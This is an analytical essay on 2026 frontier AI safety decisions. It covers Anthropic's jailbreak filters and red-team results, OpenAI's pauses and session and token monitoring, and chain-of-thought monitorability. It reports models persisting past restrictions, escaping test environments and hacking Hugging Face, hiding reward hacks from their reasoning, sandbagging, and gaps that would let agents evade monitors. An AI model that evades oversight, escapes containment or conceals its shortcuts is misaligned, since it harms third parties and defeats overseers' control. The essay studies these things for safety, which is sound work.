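| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final filters | A few hours, then about two days | Partial success, with testing unfinished at release |
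| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days on each of two methods | One attack on a browser and some simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic cited more than 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. It disclosed only in the system card that testers had spent most of those hours attacking Opus 4.8. Both models used the same second detector but different probes, because a probe has to be trained on a particular model's internal activity. The results are therefore good evidence about Fable 5's second detector and weaker evidence about its probe. Anthropic also acknowledged that entrants could not use highly automated methods, which real attackers might use.

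By the rule of three, 2,000 failed submissions put the success rate below about 1 in 670, if the attempts were independent. An attacker who can try thousands of times could still succeed at a rate near that limit. People can also share a successful jailbreak and use it repeatedly until the company blocks it, whereas an engine shutdown on one aircraft does not make another shutdown more likely.

The best evidence that the filters had improved comes from Anthropic's own automated attacker, which attempted the same short hacking tasks with several models. It completed 73% of them with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Some of the tasks were simple and could have had innocent uses, so the remaining 5% may not represent serious harm.

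The AI Security Institute's results were less reassuring. Its testers got answers to individual hacking questions within hours, and after about two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get a complete attack, but they were still trying when Anthropic released the model. The institute cautioned that the time its testers needed did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models.

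### What standard did Anthropic apply?

Anthropic argued that Fable 5 gave hackers no more help than Opus 4.8, since Opus 4.8 answered the requests that the filter caught. This is an equal-safety threshold, like the FAA's rule for twin-engine jets, and it is reasonable for a product that replaces another. But the argument holds only while the filter works, and Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks described the filters to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades". With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a working attack on an older version of the Firefox browser in 88% of trials, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. A successful jailbreak could therefore expose a model much more dangerous than Opus 4.8.

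The company also said it expected the filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and it relied on monitoring and quick repairs after that. This is a more useful standard than a success rate per attempt, because it measures the effort an attacker would need. But the standard appeared in the system card on the day of the release, and the institute's unfinished test had not yet shown that Fable 5 met it.

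In April Anthropic had promised better safeguards without specifying how good they had to be. No published rule had required it to withhold the model class, and none determined when to release it. Anthropic explained in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs its handling of catastrophic risks, had not required it to withhold the model. A second framework sorts models into two tiers by hacking ability. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower tier and treated the new filters as an extra precaution.

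Besides the outside testers in the table, the US government helped attack the safeguards before the launch. One unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These groups supplied evidence, but Anthropic made the decision and wrote the public account of it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

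### The government's reversal

On 10 June Amodei wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

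Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that recalling models for such a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

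If its tests were right, Anthropic had the better argument about this finding, because a jailbreak adds little danger when it unlocks something people can already get elsewhere. The government could reply that it had to act before anyone knew how much else the method would unlock. An anonymous repost of news coverage, *Suspending Fable 5 access*, cites an official who told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

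The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Before the release, neither side had published the conditions under which it would be reversed. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, then began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have helped in June to distinguish a narrow jailbreak from one serious enough to take a model off the market, but somebody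 would still have to decide which score leads to a recall.

### Updates and the pause in November

Anthropic kept the two levels of access when it updated the models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, with adjusted safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks. It updated Fable and Mythos again in November.

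On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one new model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

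The pause on releases is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Amodei said the delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

A filter that is good enough for one model may well be inadequate for the next. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful requests, and a new model makes each missed request three times as damaging. To keep total harm the same, the filter must miss only a third as many requests, so it must catch almost 97%. Permission for one model therefore should not carry over automatically to a stronger one, even if the filter works as well as before.

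In the passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei did not say what standard the classifiers had missed or what standard they would have to reach. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves make an improvement more likely, but outsiders cannot tell from them when the improvement will be sufficient.

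### Did safety or competition set the timetable?

Anthropic can present the year as an example of a reversible permission that worked. It withheld a dangerous model, tried safeguards on a weaker one, and released the stronger one with its most dangerous abilities blocked. It tightened the filter in June, narrowed it for biology once it had a better classifier, and stopped launching new models when the filters fell short. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

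The opposing view is that competition determined when the model came out. Anthropic expected other companies to release similar models with weaker protections within six to twelve months, which gave it a reason to be first. It wrote in June that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could", and that it had accepted overly broad filters to do so. Amodei warned in September that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI companies, takes a middle position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He says Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

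An early release is not necessarily dangerous. Anthropic launched with filters that blocked too much rather than miss more attacks to please users, so releasing early mostly hurt the users, who got weaker answers. Its decision to release before the institute finished testing is harder to defend. The institute was making progress against the final filters, and a few more weeks might have shown whether it could complete an attack. Anthropic published no safety reason for not waiting.

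The November pause is better evidence of restraint, because delaying a launch normally gives competitors time to catch up. But the pause may not have hurt Anthropic much. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose about 7% after Amodei's announcement, though investors were reacting to several pieces of news at once, so we can't tell from the rise what they thought of the pause. Anthropic also faced protests and public criticism from safety researchers, which gave it a reason to appear cautious.

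The critics have the stronger case on the June timing, although the filters were clearly much better than those on earlier models. Whether the permission is reversible depends on what Anthropic does next. If it resumes releases without publishing the standard its classifiers have met, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the filters improved or the company lost patience.

### The filters watch users, not the model's aims

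The classifiers are meant to catch people who want to misuse the model, but a model can also do damage when its user has no bad intentions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task. If a model tidying a company's records deletes files it was supposed to keep, a filter that looks for hacking or dangerous biology is unlikely to flag the deletion.

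The probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation, so it might detect a model that began hacking on its own initiative. But Anthropic trained the filter on examples of misuse and tested it against people trying to get forbidden help. Those tests do not measure how often the filter would detect a model that pursues an aim its user never gave it, or one that tries to hide what it is doing.

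Anthropic separately assessed the danger of the model taking misaligned actions of its own, by testing its behaviour and studying its internal activity. It judged the risk of serious harm from such actions to be very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. It rated monitoring as only a weak safeguard against them when other organisations use the model, because Anthropic can see much less of that use than of its own.

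Vetted users of Mythos 5 work without the hacking filter, so Anthropic relies more on choosing trustworthy people. Vetting users does not protect against a model that misbehaves on its own. Johnson reports that over the summer, models from several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, got out of their test environments, and some hacked real systems while pursuing a goal. Anthropic later suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models.

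## OpenAI's paused models and the monitoring that let them resume

Anthropic's filters are mainly meant to catch people who want to misuse a model. OpenAI paused work several times in 2026 because its own models had exceeded their permissions while working on tasks staff had given them. Each time, it resumed the work under closer monitoring but still prohibited the riskiest part.

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI paused | What stayed off limits when work resumed |
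|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Employees' use of a long-running model | Anything beyond limited internal use |
| July and August | Several kinds of training and testing | The largest planned training run, and work on the Astra model that did not yet meet new security rules |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Live internet access during frontier training |

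### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause. Some employees had access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. It had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way to finish the task.

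In one internal test, staff told the model to share its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. But the public instructions for the task were to post results on an open website, and after about an hour of trying, the model posted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the method, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody was hurt, but pausing the model afterwards could not make the information private again.

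A restriction that used to be good enough can fail against a more persistent model. Suppose a restriction stops 99% of attempts. A model's chance of getting past it rises from 1% with one attempt to 95% with 300 independent attempts. Testing the restriction on models that gave up early therefore tells us little about how well it will hold against a model that keeps trying.

### From single actions to whole sessions

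Many safety controls check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions, prompt the user about sensitive ones and allow the rest. But a series of allowed steps can still have an unacceptable result. Opening a customer list, compressing a file and sending an email are ordinary office tasks, but together they may amount to a data leak. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. It wrote, both to the user and in its chain of thought, that it was working around a control.

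Checking each action more strictly would create too many false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it will interrupt about 63% of harmless 1,000-action sessions. A looser check would interrupt fewer sessions but miss more of the steps that matter.

OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and decides whether to resume. A false alarm therefore delays the session but doesn't destroy hours of work. One weakness is that the user, who wants the task finished, may be too quick to dismiss a real alarm.

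OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it also trained this one to remember them better. It built new tests from the failures it had seen and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

### What the replays showed

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

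OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed or how many harmful actions the monitor caught, so outsiders cannot calculate a detection rate. "Considerably more" could mean an improvement from 20% to 50% or from 60% to 95%. The company also named no threshold the monitor had to reach before access could resume, and reported no outside review. Even if it had replayed 30 harmful actions and found no serious misses, the true rate of serious misses could still be nearly 10%, by the rule of three.

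OpenAI acknowledges that the model may act differently in each replay, partly because of randomness and partly because engineers cannot perfectly reconstruct the original environment. If the model behaves well in a replay, that run does not show whether the monitor would have caught the original misbehaviour. Running the monitor on the original records avoids this problem, although records can't show what the model would do after an interruption. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists tests on recorded incidents among the company's methods, along with simulated attacks and audits of current internal activity.

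The situations probably favoured the monitor too. They came from failures OpenAI had already noticed, and the company had designed its new tests around such failures. A monitor is likely to do better on problems its designers know about than on new ones.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to enter other employees' machines and failed. The first command would have affected only one machine, but both cases ended harmlessly partly by luck, and a severity rating should reflect what an action could have done.

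The evidence was probably enough for the permission OpenAI gave. Access was limited, the monitor could interrupt a session, and the company could withdraw the model, so a wrong decision would have done limited damage. The same evidence would be much too weak for a public release. OpenAI has since tuned the safeguards, aiming to interrupt users less often without weakening protection, but it gave no figures to show that it has succeeded.

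### The work that nobody was monitoring

The same week OpenAI published this account, it disclosed a much more serious failure. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had left a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

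According to *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. It relied on the closed environment to contain them. At the time, its monitoring focused on employees' use of frontier models and on the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

A monitor's detection rate applies only where the monitor runs:

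overall detection rate = share of harmful activity covered × detection rate within that share.

A monitor that covers half of all harmful episodes and catches 90% of those it covers catches 45% overall. OpenAI could therefore catch more harmful episodes by extending an imperfect monitor to new areas than by perfecting it where it already runs.

This time there was an outside investigation, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI use to analyse about 1,300 transcripts left by the models (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). The transcripts contained far too much text for people to read, so METR had to rely on AI agents whose reports it could not fully trust. Outside review of the smaller episode with the long-running model would presumably have been much cheaper.

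### Monitoring at every token

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some resume under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

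OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Each time a model produces a token, which is a word or part of a word, activation classifiers check the model's internal activity for signs of trouble. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

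Activation classifiers need little extra computation because they reuse calculations that the model has already made. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes similar detectors for models that cheat to earn rewards and says they are efficient enough to work in real time. Suppose a classifier adds 1% to the cost of running a model and refers 5% of the activity to an investigator that costs twice as much as the activity it checks. Monitoring then adds 1% + 5% × 200%, or 11%, to the cost of running the model, compared with 200% if the investigator checked everything.

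The later stages also reduce false alarms. If classifiers wrongly flagged only one token in a million, they would still raise 1,000 false alarms for every billion tokens. People could not investigate that many quickly enough, so the automated investigators have to dismiss most of them.

The drawback of this design is that the investigators never review episodes the classifiers miss. If the classifiers flag 90% of harmful episodes and the investigators confirm 90% of those, the system catches only 81%. Improving the investigators alone could not raise that figure above 90%.

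Anthropic's misuse filter for Fable 5 has a similar structure, but OpenAI's system monitors for a model misbehaving on its own, which may be a harder task. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, notes that earlier systems of this kind from Anthropic and Google DeepMind focused on misuse and did not address the possibility of a model learning during training to evade its detectors.

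OpenAI required the new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model still in development, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely. With a fixed amount of computing power, monitoring would leave about a sixth less for the models' own work. That is a large reduction, but much smaller than the loss from not running the models at all.

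### Thirty minutes to rule out a violation

Under the August system, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring finds concerning activity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

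Under OpenAI's rule, uncertainty after half an hour is itself a reason to stop. This puts the burden of proof on continuing, the reverse of what happened at the Byron nuclear plant.

But up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause, even if everyone meets the targets. The long-running model took about an hour to get past its restriction and publish its results. Monitoring at that speed can limit a slow intrusion, but it cannot reliably prevent a single destructive act.

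OpenAI later made it faster to stop a model once staff have decided to. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of that decision. If the system itself fails, the models stop too, much as a nuclear plant must give up its extra power when its flow meter is out of service for too long. Neither safeguard helps when the monitor keeps running but misses the problem.

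### What the Critical rating required

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its *Preparedness Framework*. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

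OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company has no plans to release it. Nolan quotes a stronger promise from the same document, that OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards fit for a Critical model.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. In mid-August a significant number of activities were still on hold, and the company moved safety research to the new environments first. It can argue that the partial pause kept the promise, because the framework required a halt only until it had specified the standards. It also had a practical reason to continue some work, since it needed to run the model to test the safeguards.

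Critics thought OpenAI should have acted sooner. Nolan reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, believed the models in the Hugging Face attack had already reached the Critical level. Johnson conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. When it announced its concerns about Astra two weeks later, it said Astra had not taken part in the attack.

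A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics accused OpenAI of omitting a safeguard that its framework required for models with a high cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It is much harder to dispute whether an engine has shut down. A condition meant to stop dangerous work needs wording that people can apply quickly, before they know whether they will like the result.

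Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework by 18 August. The old rules assumed that most of the danger came with release, but a model that can break out of a test environment is dangerous before release.

### Training resumes without the internet

On 20 September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after its monitors detected that a configuration error had given a research model limited internet access. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, the model had connected to another company's chatbot.

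Monitoring let OpenAI discover the breach and respond, but only after the model had reached the internet. The company strengthened the barriers and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out. It had kept a few connections after the July attack for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that employees also resumed using the models.

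OpenAI kept live internet access forbidden in frontier training. It said that none of alignment research, monitoring or the security of internet infrastructure was yet good enough to allow it. The ban will last until the company judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of unauthorised action online, so better monitoring could in principle end it. OpenAI has not given a numerical threshold for a sufficient reduction.

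Keeping the models off the live internet let OpenAI resume most of the work with less certainty about its monitors. A model that misbehaves in a closed environment can damage OpenAI's own systems, but it has to break through several barriers before it can harm anyone else. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the models can still learn from material that OpenAI provides offline. But they can't practise on the live internet, so OpenAI can't see how they behave there before employees start using them.

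METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system earlier in the year. In October, these outside evaluators reported several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

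During the September pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to document safety before any frontier training run continues. In November, OpenAI began a pilot with outside assessors, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Astra's release and the three reviews

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by October. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a 26 October addendum extending Astra's system card to a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and the company's October account of its monitoring has a section on outside use of Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

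A Critical rating describes what a model can do, but the decision to release it also depends on what the safeguards prevent. OpenAI can therefore call a model Critical and still release it without contradicting itself, much as Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters on its hacking skills. In both cases, the public is protected only while the safeguards hold. During development, OpenAI can also limit who uses the model and cut it off from the internet, but a public product has to withstand misuse attempts by anyone with an account.

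On 18 November the company described how a model now moves towards release in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. As EconoTimes reports, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage:

- In research, the model has no live internet access. Monitors track everything it does, and if it reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
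- Before employees can use it elsewhere in the company, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.
- Before public release, the company runs more tests and examines the alerts from employees' use. Outside parties also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

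OpenAI grants permission in stages, and evidence from employees' use informs its decision about the public. The ban on internet access can coexist with a product that uses the internet because a model first goes online after OpenAI has trained it to behave safely and tested it, when the company has more reason to trust it. The weak point is that first contact with the live internet, because good behaviour in a closed environment may not carry over.

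OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when they needed more time to meet its safety standards. If so, the reviews can delay a product. But under the framework in force before the rewrite, a group of OpenAI leaders recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could accept or reject the advice, and a committee of its board oversaw the process. So the people who decided whether the evidence was good enough worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

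California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents left their test environments, and wants a court to order safeguards, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The first figure counts incidents and the second counts organisations, but by either measure the failures appear to have been far more common than the few episodes that led to a pause.

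## How far a model's written reasoning and internal activity can be trusted as evidence

The monitoring that let OpenAI resume work on its paused models covers the models' actions, their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers) and their internal activity (the numbers a model computes as it produces each word). The last two can help show why a model did something, and whether it behaves well only because it suspects a test. But training can make written reasoning less informative without anyone noticing, and researchers mostly test their detectors on bad behaviour they created themselves.

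### What behaviour leaves out

Suppose a coding model deletes a test that its program keeps failing. It may have misread its instructions or be trying to make the program look finished. The deletion looks the same either way, but clearer instructions will help only in the first case. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a case at Google DeepMind in which a model seemed to be acting to preserve itself. Investigators traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Someone who saw only the behaviour might have restricted the model for the wrong reason.

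A clean record in trials is good evidence only if the model behaves the same way in real use. An aircraft engine runs the same whether or not engineers are measuring it, but a model can read the description of its own test. If it recognises that it is being tested, the trials may show only how it behaves during tests.

### Measuring written reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The monitor is usually another AI model. OpenAI's researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, of three types:

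- In an intervention test, they change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer.
- In a process test, experts list the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- In an outcome test, researchers can verify some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

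The basic score combines the two error rates:

score = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate scores 0.89, as does one with a 99% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate. In a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, the first monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100,000. The score is useful for comparing models, but a safety case needs both rates.

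In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and answers alone. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitorability was very low in the worst case, a test of whether a model changes its judgement to please the user. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though the company warned that much larger runs might.

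OpenAI found that developers can also make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. Such a model could nearly match a larger one, though it used more computing power. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. The reasoning the model wrote before it replied was more useful to monitors than the reply alone.

Written reasoning can be useful to a monitor without describing everything the model computes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the work, but omissions matter when they hide something the monitor needs.

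Shah and Farquhar argue that such omissions are most common on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. When a task is too hard for that, the important information should appear in the chain of thought. This is a good reason to trust written reasoning as evidence about a long, complicated attack, but it offers little reassurance about a single destructive command that takes little thought.

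New kinds of model could weaken this argument. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that a model that refines many words at once, instead of writing them one after another, was about as easy to monitor as a comparable ordinary model, although it wrote shorter reasoning. In one category the model never misbehaved, so the monitor had nothing to detect. OpenAI expects this problem to grow as models become better behaved.

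### How a score can mislead

Late in one of OpenAI's large training runs, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. This made its monitorability seem to fall on a sandbagging test, and it looked as if the model was learning to hide what it was doing until Guan and colleagues found the actual cause.

The error came from chance. For each problem, the researchers gave the model 30 attempts with an intervention meant to cause sandbagging and 30 without it. They estimated

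effect = rate of the behaviour with the intervention − rate without it

and scored the monitor only on problems where the estimate was positive. But when the true effect is zero, about half of the estimates are positive by luck. The monitor was losing points for failing to detect something that had not happened.

Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the attempts to select problems with an effect clearly above chance, and score the monitor on the other 40%. This keeps the same lucky result from both selecting a problem and inflating its score. From about step 600 of the run, too few problems passed this check for them to report a score.

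*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) warns that a higher detection score does not necessarily mean a monitor has become better at detecting answers caused by an intervention, such as a hint. Suppose a model picks answer B in 40 of 100 attempts without a hint and in 60 of 100 with one. The hint probably caused only about 20 of those 60 answers. If the model learns to mention the hint whenever it picks B, the score may rise partly because of answers the model would have given without the hint.

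Researchers also measure how well models can control their written reasoning when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this difficulty as reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning will find it harder to mislead a monitor. But not every model has this difficulty. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

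*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on the task and on how the researchers measured monitorability. More control doesn't necessarily mean poorer monitorability, so a developer has to measure both.

### When a penalty reached the reasoning

In October 2026 Google disclosed a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and no production model came out of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that Cheng quotes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) announced the company's wider safety findings.

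During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the frequency of hacking-related words stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused their decline in the first run.

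Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, and the monitor catches every shortcut the model mentions but no others.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned, so the monitor raises an alarm | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned, so the monitor misses them | 11 | 46 |
| Detection rate | 89% | 64% |

Alarms fall by about a tenth while missed shortcuts quadruple. A cruder monitor that just counted suspicious words would show a 61% improvement. The table is only an illustration, because Google's 26% refers to signs of hacking, not a count of hacks.

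The number of true alarms equals the number of harmful acts multiplied by the detection rate, so a drop in alarms can mean fewer harmful acts or a worse monitor. A developer can't distinguish the two from the alarm count alone. Google could because it also examined the solutions, which do not depend on what the model's reasoning reveals.

OpenAI found that automated graders had accidentally seen the chains of thought (CoT) of some recent models during reinforcement learning. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that this did not damage monitorability. Anthropic also exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the process that sets a model's rewards, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error affected Opus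 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos before anyone noticed.

The difference may lie in what the graders rewarded. Google penalized shortcuts, so the model gained by not mentioning them, whereas a grader that merely has access to the reasoning may hardly take it into account. Either way, a safety case can't simply assume that training left the reasoning alone, because three leading developers have found that it didn't in at least one of their own runs.

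### How detectors read internal activity

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To build an activation classifier, researchers collect activations from examples with and without some behaviour, and a program learns how much weight to give each number. In the simplest kind,

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

where the a's are activations, the w's are the learned weights and b is a constant. The classifier flags the activity if the score passes a threshold.

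Neel Nanda, who leads work on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that these classifiers are "really simple, really boring" but work. Shah and Farquhar report that Google uses them in its products to detect misuse. The classifiers' weakness is that they learn whatever separates the two sets of examples. If researchers produced all their dishonest examples by telling a model to lie, the classifier may have learned to recognise the instruction instead of the dishonesty.

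Feature-based methods try to identify the model's concepts first. This is hard because a model seems to have more concepts than neurons, its basic computing units, and spreads many concepts across the same ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of patterns, or features, using only a few at a time:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with most of the f's equal to zero.

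Each d is a pattern and each f is its strength. Researchers work out what a feature means from the text that activates it.

Researchers can change the strength of a feature inside a model and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Such an experiment shows that a feature influences behaviour and does not merely accompany it. Researchers can also trace how features activate one another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which helps activate "Austin".

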